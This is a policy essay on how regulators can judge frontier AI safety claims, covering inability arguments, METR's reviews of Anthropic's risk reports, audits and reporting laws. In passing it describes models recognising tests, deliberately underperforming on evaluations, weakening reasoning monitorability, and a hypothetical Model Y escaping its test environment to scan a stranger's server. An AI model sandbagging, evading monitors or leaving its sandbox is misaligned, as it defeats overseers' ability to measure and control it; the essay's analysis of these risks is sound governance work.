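The simplest safety case is that a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues used this "inability argument" in their 2024 sketch of a safety case for the models of the time. If the argument holds, it doesn't matter whether attackers can defeat the model's refusals or whether the model has hidden aims.

The argument needs tests that the model fails, and these are running out. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement relied partly on past trends and a small amount of information from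 Anthropic, so it was more an informed estimate than a test result.

OpenAI has largely lost the argument that its models are too weak at hacking to be dangerous. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold, and OpenAI later gave the model that rating. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a Critical model, even during development.

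A developer in this position has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm. Both are harder to show because attackers keep adapting and models can recognise tests. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. METR's reviews of Anthropic, discussed below, suggest this is still largely true.

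Even a sound inability argument holds only for a limited time. Buhl and colleagues leave a margin in their sketch for a year of improvements in prompting and software tools, and for some further training. Once improvements to the model have used up that margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

### Affirmative safety and declared assumptions

Under an approach called "affirmative safety", a developer bears the burden of proving that a model's risk is below a set threshold before proceeding. None of the reporting laws described earlier requires this.

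No developer could show by testing alone that the yearly risk of a disaster is below one in 10 million, because that would take an enormous number of trials. Most of the support would have to come from reasoning, which depends on assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers state those assumptions openly.

A developer that infers safety from a model's failure on tests makes at least three of them:

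- the testers thought of every important threat
- a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task they stand for
- the testers drew out everything the model can do

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse. Testers have to match human attackers, and they can give themselves advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, because it might find a route that no human had considered or deliberately do badly on the test.

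Predicting that future models will be safe requires further assumptions. One is that tests can catch warning signs before a dangerous ability arrives. Pistillo's proposal to test for precursory capabilities also depends on this. Barnett and Thiergart reply that nobody has a method for predicting how long the gap between the warning signs and the ability will be, or whether there will be one.

They propose that developers publish and justify their assumptions, that outside experts review the justifications, and that development stop if the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions should hold "with very high probability". Combined with their view of autonomous models, that standard would probably halt much of frontier development today. Someone who finds that unacceptable can still support the duty to declare. If a developer never explains why its harmless tasks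 are good stand-ins, an official can send the report back without deciding how much risk society should tolerate.

### Facts, process and adequacy

According to premise 3, a regulator without a criterion can't tell a true safety claim from a false one. That depends on what the regulator is checking.

Many claims are about facts, such as whether the developer ran a test, which version of the model it tested, and what the result was. Anthropic's account of its four incidents shows how an outside check can expose a factual error even without a safety threshold. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, after using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which was in a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while assembling material to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million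 transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

A regulator can also check whether the developer followed its own framework, which is the issue in the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers. Vague commitments are harder to check. An official can confirm that OpenAI's advisory group met and made a recommendation, but to confirm that the company "sufficiently minimized" a risk, the official must first decide how much is sufficient.

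That last question is about adequacy, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Premise 3 is correct here, since nobody can say that a risk is below the limit when there is no limit. But even without a limit, a verifier can check whether the evidence supports the developer's own claim. If a company says that a risk is very low but its tests could not have detected a high one, the claim is unsupported whatever the limit is.

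### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has been publishing arguments about its models' risks since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

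The rating rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways in which things could go wrong. The third claim, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, has four supports:

- experience with earlier models
- experience with training processes designed to be adversarial
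- an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models
- a direct assessment of their alignment

Anthropic calls misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds alone, but "very unlikely" overall. Weaker findings can support a stronger conclusion if they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each of the four checks would miss a badly misaligned model one time in four. If the misses are independent, all four checks would miss it only once in 256 times. But the chance stays close to one in four if the model gets past every check in the same way, for instance by recognising tests. Anthropic acknowledges among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

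Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave an outside review of Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on October 20. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The two judgements are compatible because a risk can be low even if the methods used to assess it would have missed a higher one. Jurkovic and colleagues believed the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

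Passing a weak safety check provides little evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that the checks pass 95 percent of good models and 80 percent of misaligned ones. After a pass, the chance of misalignment is still about 9 percent. If the checks passed only 5 percent of misaligned models, it would drop to about 0.6 percent.

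In effect, the reviewers asked whether Anthropic's methods would have given a different answer if the risk had been higher. Reviewers can ask this without an official limit on catastrophic risk, but there is no fixed standard for a passing answer, so another competent reviewer might have been satisfied more easily. The review also leaves open whether a low risk of catastrophe is acceptable, which a licensing authority would have to decide.

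METR had already distinguished between whether a safety claim is true and whether the developer's report supports it. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of Anthropic's sub-claims weak. METR would have been less confident in that conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An authority deciding whether to allow a release would not have that evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report's February edition did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

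The October verdict may not last long, because it depends mainly on the limits of the models' abilities (an argument from inability), and Anthropic's next models will probably be more capable.

### Access and levels of assurance

The October review, which Jurkovic and colleagues call "relatively lightweight", used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

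*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for frontier AI generally. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

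Under the proposal, auditors could query a model, examine its internal workings and training process, read minutes of decisions and records of how the company uses its computing power, and interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Because a model or its software can change within days, auditors would state the conditions on which each finding depends, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

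Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR again agreed that, as of July 15, catastrophic risk was low, but it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Better access did not remove the uncertainty, even about whether a model had passed a threshold that Anthropic itself had set.

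Most readers can't check METR's reasoning either. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. The public can rely on the conclusion of such an audit only if people have good reason to trust the auditor.

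OpenAI has begun something similar. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors who will examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The arrangements include a secure workspace at the company, conversations with employees, a dispute procedure and conflict-of-interest rules. Brundage and colleagues had asked for several of these. The programme is voluntary, so a regulator that wanted to rely on it would need the power to make OpenAI continue it.

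### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of ability.

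OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. By then, the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. Other measures are easier for an outsider to check. For example, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

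Applying safety cases to training extends the idea substantially. The invented safety case for Model X covers only what customers can do with a finished model, so it would have been irrelevant to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. But under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If safety cases go through the same process, OpenAI will write the argument, judge it and benefit if it succeeds. That would make it hard to maintain the presumption that a system is unsafe until shown otherwise.

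### The objection that frameworks claim too much confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers are very far from proving anything. The essay appeared in a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Thiergart also worked, but the views are those of its three authors alone. They examined five companies' frameworks published between 2023 and early 2025 and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or described a process for estimating the probability of the dangers.

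Collman and colleagues also object to the frameworks' wording. Google DeepMind's framework describes safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks, but the company can only know which models it has *assessed* as posing them. A test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, yet the frameworks treat the result as an upper bound. Anthropic promised in its policy to make a compelling case that none of the threats it left out carried substantial risk, but it left out highly persuasive models because it did not understand them well enough.

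Developers could answer that some of this criticism is out of date. In its 2026 report, Anthropic gives an overall rating, lists the report's limitations and argues explicitly that its list of threats is sufficient. But the overall rating is still a word rather than a number, and METR's review supports the complaint that the evidence doesn't justify much confidence.

Collman and colleagues expect critics to dispute any number a company publishes, and they regard that as the purpose of publishing it. They seem right, despite the more general objection that a made-up probability misleads people more than an honest "low" does. Two people can both accept "low" while one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000, and a number would expose the disagreement. A regulator should still treat the number as a statement of belief, not a measurement.

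Collman and colleagues' demand that companies account for dangers nobody has thought of is harder to meet. A safety case can allow for such dangers by including margins and expiry dates, and by counting ignorance against the developer. This would not satisfy them, because they suspect that an honest accounting would show the present risk to be unacceptable. Their suspicion is a prediction, and METR's best guess that risk is low is some evidence against it, at least for the models of July 2026.

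Their own comparison with the petroleum industry suggests a more practical answer. Petroleum companies distinguish known risks, which they have documented, from unknown risks, which the company did not expect even if some employee did. Investigators of accidents and near misses try to turn unknown risks into known ones. Each known risk then needs either a plan to reduce it or a manager's explicit approval.

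## Whether to define safety first or require reports first

Petroleum companies may have a manager approve each known risk, but somebody still has to decide how much risk the manager can approve. Legislators can set that limit for AI before they ask developers for evidence, or collect reports now and set it later. Other proposals would make developers disclose the value judgements behind their tests, or would let private verifiers, standards bodies or government testers set the criteria. Supporters of these approaches agree that criteria are missing but disagree about what a government should do in the meantime.

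An invented report helps to compare the proposals. A developer plans to release Model Y next month and tells a regulator that:

- the model completed 46 of 100 simulated break-ins without human help, and the company's own limit is 50
- testers gave it one attempt at each simulation and stopped after two weeks
- during the tests it once left its test environment and scanned a stranger's server, without doing any damage
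- the company considers the remaining risk acceptable

### Definitions first

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds", and the fifth is the absence of proof of safety before release. The committee wants the government to define the harms and decide which risks society should accept, answering to Parliament and taking advice from researchers and industry. It also notes that the UK has no legislation on frontier AI, so its AI Security Institute depends on developers' goodwill for access to models before release. The fifth gap depends on the first, because evidence can't show that a risk is acceptable until somebody has decided what is acceptable.

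The committee's list does not set the order in which its measures should be adopted, though. The MPs also want mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and a power to halt deployment, and they warn that no single approach is enough. Their suggestions include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Britain's workplace safety law imposed a similar open-ended duty years before the regulator published any risk figures.

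An American proposal from the same month, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is much firmer about the order. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would first agree on a common hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The agencies would publish it within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then check that each model's safeguards matched its level. According to the proposal, "nothing else works" without such standards, because regulators then can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them, and courts struggle to decide who is liable.

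The best argument for defining safety first is that the developer no longer decides where the limit is. If the scale started a higher hazard level at 40 break-ins out of 100, an official could place Model Y in that level and require the matching safeguards, even though the developer had set its own limit at 50. The developer would have known the boundary in advance, and its competitors would face the same one.

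But the agencies would have to produce the scale, and the existing scales they would copy cover easier cases. The Department of Energy can sort nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold. The government's biosafety levels for laboratories depend largely on which organism the staff handle. Nobody can measure a model's potential for loss of control in a comparable way, especially while models can detect that they are being tested. Six months might be enough to produce a decent provisional scale for hacking, but probably not for loss of control.

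If every other duty depends on the scale, waiting for it also means that the official gets no report on Model Y in the meantime and doesn't hear about the scanned server. The proposal would have agencies test the scale against real incidents, so they need information about incidents before they can finish it. A government that wants good definitions therefore has a reason to require at least some reports first.

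### Reports first

In 2025, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy argued for starting with transparency, and Singer and colleagues built on that argument in their November 2026 Carnegie report. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that regulates early may entrench bad rules, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Reporting offers a way out of the dilemma because a state can require it without knowing much about the risks.

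Singer and colleagues don't think SB 53 is enough. They write that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The group included people who know the law well. One member has since joined the California state office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which the law also affects.

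*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that legislators who demand strong evidence of a danger before they regulate may never get it, because companies hold much of the evidence and no law makes them share it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper concludes that AI regulation should first aim to help people find, study and debate the risks. The same reasoning applies to postponing reporting duties until "safety" has a definition. The paper is less helpful on when a government has enough evidence to act.

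OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also proposes starting with safeguards on which there is consensus now, then learning from experience and strengthening the rules as models improve. As a developer, OpenAI has an obvious interest in light duties at the start, but it also asks for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment.

An official in a reports-first system could question the report on Model Y. A score of 46 out of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't show that the model's true success rate is below the company's limit of 50. The official could ask for more simulations, for the result when the model gets several attempts, and for an explanation of how the model reached the stranger's server. But if the developer answered every question truthfully and released the model anyway, a pure reporting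 law would give the official no way to object.

The most serious objection is that nobody may ever turn the reports into criteria. SB 53 orders a yearly review of who must report, but not of what counts as a catastrophic risk. American nuclear regulators took 32 years to set a numerical goal. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They asked Congress to have the government, rather than the companies, set those standards. They also complained that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were following best practice or even their own commitments. If that is accurate, lawmakers are not getting the evidence they need to write the criteria.

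Companies' reports may also be a poor basis for a common standard. Suppose another developer's model completes 20 of 50 simulated break-ins. Those simulations might be much harder than Model Y's, so an official couldn't tell which model was more dangerous. A legislature could avoid this by requiring every developer to run a few of the same tests alongside its own. It could then use the comparable results to choose a provisional limit.

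Much of the disagreement about whether definitions or reports should come first depends on how soon people think a catastrophe might happen. Someone who expects a decade of gradual progress can wait for several years of reports before setting limits, while someone who thinks next year's models could cause mass casualties would rather set a crude limit now and correct it later. A wrong limit is easier to correct if an agency can change it without new legislation, so who sets the limit matters almost as much as when it is set.

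### Disclosing the developer's choices

Martino Lena doubts that regulators can set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing this fast. The proposal for a public list of developers' judgement calls is meant for the next revision of the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Office would own the list, which could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. For each item, the developer would record what it decided and on what principle.

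OpenAI's scoring of refusals is one of Martino Lena's three examples. In another, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway. The company treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard and said it would accept no further loss of monitoring. With better science, researchers could measure the loss more accurately, but someone would still have to decide how much is too much.

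In the third example, Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test its model Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but thinks a regulator shouldn't have to rely on a company's motives happening to favour safety.

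The developer of Model Y would have to explain why it set the limit at 50, gave the model one attempt, and stopped testing after two weeks. An official might find that two competitors use a limit of 30 and allow ten attempts. That comparison would be hard to make from an ordinary report, where the limit looks like a technical detail.

The main weakness of Martino Lena's proposal is that it deliberately leaves developers free to make each choice as they like. A company could give a well-written reason for every lenient decision and change nothing. The regulator would also have to foresee where the important judgements occur, and developers might keep quiet about any that the regulator's list left out. Still, the AI Office could draw up a first version of the list from public documents, without waiting for a definition of safety. The list would make a reporting law considerably more useful,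 though it can't replace a limit.

### Leaving the criteria to verifiers and testers

California's new independent verification organizations resemble an idea that the think tank Fathom has promoted. Its vice president, Shana Mansbach, explained it at a February 2026 panel, recorded in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). The government would choose the outcomes it wants, such as child safety, data privacy and the ability to control a system, and authorize private organizations to develop tests and certify the systems that pass.

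Mansbach thinks regulators can't keep up with AI and that too few technical experts work outside the leading laboratories. Competing verifiers could update their tests faster than an agency could amend a rule. Developers would have reason to seek a certificate because it could help them get insurance, attract customers, and defend themselves in court. A court would presume that a certified company had taken proper care unless the other side proved otherwise.

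A verifier could give Model Y ten attempts at each simulation, find that it completes 63, and refuse to certify it. The developer would then lose the legal and commercial benefits of certification. But the developer might still be free to release the model, or might go to a more lenient verifier.

Competition among verifiers could make tests worse, since the companies being tested are the verifiers' customers. Mansbach expects a "race to the top" like the one she sees in product certification. But an electrical appliance that catches fire soon embarrasses whoever certified it, while a verifier that underestimates the risk of a rare AI catastrophe could look reliable for years. The government would need to recognise and remove lenient verifiers, probably by comparing their results on the same models, and it would have to know enough about good testing to do that.

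Delegation also doesn't remove the value judgements. Another panellist, the Japanese legal scholar Hiroki Hibuka, said that people have to decide democratically how many deaths from self-driving cars are acceptable. Even choosing whether to compare accident rates on a straight highway or in a complicated city is a policy choice, because it affects which cars look safe. If a government asks verifiers to ensure "controllability" and leaves the rest to them, it has handed them many of these judgements.

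Standards bodies could write common tests without competing for customers, as Pistillo proposed for the skills that lead to dangerous abilities. Britain is taking an early step toward this. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) announced work with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards. Risks now appear during development as well as after release, and the institute thinks existing practices have fallen behind. It does not want to impose requirements itself.

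This route relies on the people who know most about frontier models and needs no new law. For Model Y, the institute might recommend ten attempts per simulation and better isolation of the test environment. The developer could ignore the advice, much as Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 from the institute. A standard that companies help to write may require only what they already do.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft argues that these models may have new abilities that nobody understands well, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that private testers lack. Governments would set safety and robustness standards that build on industry practice, and would keep the final say over requirements and important decisions.

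Microsoft's proposal would give an official access to Model Y itself as well as the developer's account of it. Government testers could try the model against realistic copies of a power company's network and might find that 46 was far too low. They could also repeat the test with the developer's safeguards switched off. The official would then depend much less on the company's honesty, but would still need a rule for deciding which result should stop the release. Microsoft wants governments to have legal authority to impose graduated measures, from extra testing and monitoring to restrictions on computing power. It also favours limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as systems become more capable and independent.

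### The federal testing framework and the June withdrawal

The federal government has already restricted frontier models without publishing the framework for its own testing programme. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary arrangement to let the government see leading models up to 30 days before release. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* said an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

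The order says it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the same section sets up a government benchmark for telling when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That benchmark could become a real criterion, at least for deciding which models need closer attention.

The government soon went beyond voluntary testing. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. The ban ended all public access, presumably because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough. Later in June, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the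 government's request. Anthropic's models returned on July 1.

Critics with quite different politics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress called the framework "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion within the month. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treated the episode as further evidence that everyone involved needs more stable regulation.

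Very little about the criteria became public. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not released the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a developer in the programme could still share a model with other governments. Officials were still refusing to release details in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

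The Center for American Progress quotes one description of the models concerned: general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today’s most advanced models". This description is much harder to apply than a computing threshold. A developer would need to know which models count as today's most advanced, which of their abilities matter, and whether a model that matches them in programming but not in biology is covered.

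The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn about weaknesses in real systems. But officials could publish the kinds of harm they test for, the limit for each, and the procedure for appeals while keeping the test questions classified. The commentator on the executive order objected that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so many of the people building the models can't learn how the system works.

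The June withdrawal shows that a government can act without an agreed criterion for safety, since the Commerce Department took two models off the market. But a demand for proof can be enforceable and still be close to arbitrary if the criteria aren't published. A developer that wants to prove its next model safe can't tell from the public record what it would have to show. Outsiders also can't check whether the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike, or whether officials were right to restrict the models in June and allow them back in July.

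### The White House accord

On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

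A month without standards is not a big problem, because new auditors can use the time to learn how the company works and can already check whether it ran the tests it reported and followed its own framework. The scope of the standards matters more. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to check itself, such as requiring a second person to approve a release. An auditor might confirm that the developer of Model Y followed all of them and still have no basis for saying whether 46 successful break-ins are too many.

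### Evidence that reporting improves criteria or conduct

Reporting laws for frontier AI are too new to judge with confidence. Singer and colleagues describe California's law as an experiment, but it has no control group. If a company becomes more careful, it may be responding to the law, or to competitors, customers or a frightening incident.

The best evidence for requiring reports first is that the summer's incidents exposed gaps in California's list of reportable events, and both OpenAI and Governor Newsom responded with proposals to widen it. So information about real events can improve a legal definition within months. However, most of that information did not come from mandatory reports, so the episode does not yet show that reporting laws help governments learn.

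A clearer success would be a safety limit based on a figure from developers' reports. The announcement of California's November proposals contains no such figure. The law has sometimes influenced developers instead, as when OpenAI copied its legal definition of severe harm from SB 53.

There is better evidence that developers' safeguards have improved. On the February panel, Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, said that in early 2025 British government testers could find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's refusals on many different requests, within minutes. A year later, it took them seven to ten hours for the newest models. This large change in conduct, or at least in its results, happened mostly before SB 53 took effect. Testing by skilled attackers may have contributed more to it than written reports did. Clare also warned that such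 safeguards are still applied inconsistently across the industry.

Evidence about openness is mixed. Scores on the transparency index rose after researchers began publishing them but later fell, and Zhu found no sign that companies explained changes to their frameworks better once SB 53 applied. Public grades, such as those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), give companies another reason to improve, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of a law.

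The EU may soon provide a more direct test of whether a reporting duty changes a developer's conduct. The AI Office has judged one of OpenAI's incident reports insufficient and opened an investigation. If OpenAI supplies a fuller account and changes its testing as a result, outsiders will be able to trace that change to the reporting duty.

### Reports that nobody reads or judges

A reporting regime can also make people feel safer than they are. If a developer announces that it has filed its safety report with the state, many readers will assume that somebody has checked the report and found the model safe. The developer may later cite the filing in court as evidence that it was careful.

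Officials should at least be able to read the reports they receive. With roughly five frontier laboratories, SB 53 would produce about 20 quarterly summaries of internal risk a year, plus incident reports, which a small team of specialists could manage. An important notice can still go astray, as when OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare breach to a general public inbox of the Australian government. A named contact and a deadline for replying would largely solve this problem.

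Judging the reports is harder. If an official reads every page about Model Y but has no limit to apply and says nothing, the developer and the public may take the silence as acceptance. The report could also contain an error that no reader would notice. Anthropic's biological filters did not cover its contractors' traffic for eleven months, and a sincere report on those filters during that time would have falsely reassured its readers.

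Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders can't correct mistakes in a report they never see. California keeps the quarterly summaries confidential, and the federal testing framework is unpublished. Some of this secrecy is justified, but the public then has to rely almost entirely on officials who may not have assessed the companies' claims.

A legislature could reduce false assurance by making the agency publish whether it had only received each report, had checked the facts in it, or had also judged the remaining risk against a stated limit. For Model Y, the agency could say that it had confirmed the score of 46 and the scan of the stranger's server, but had not judged whether the risk was acceptable. The law could also give the agency a deadline to set a provisional limit for cyberattacks or explain publicly why it still can't.
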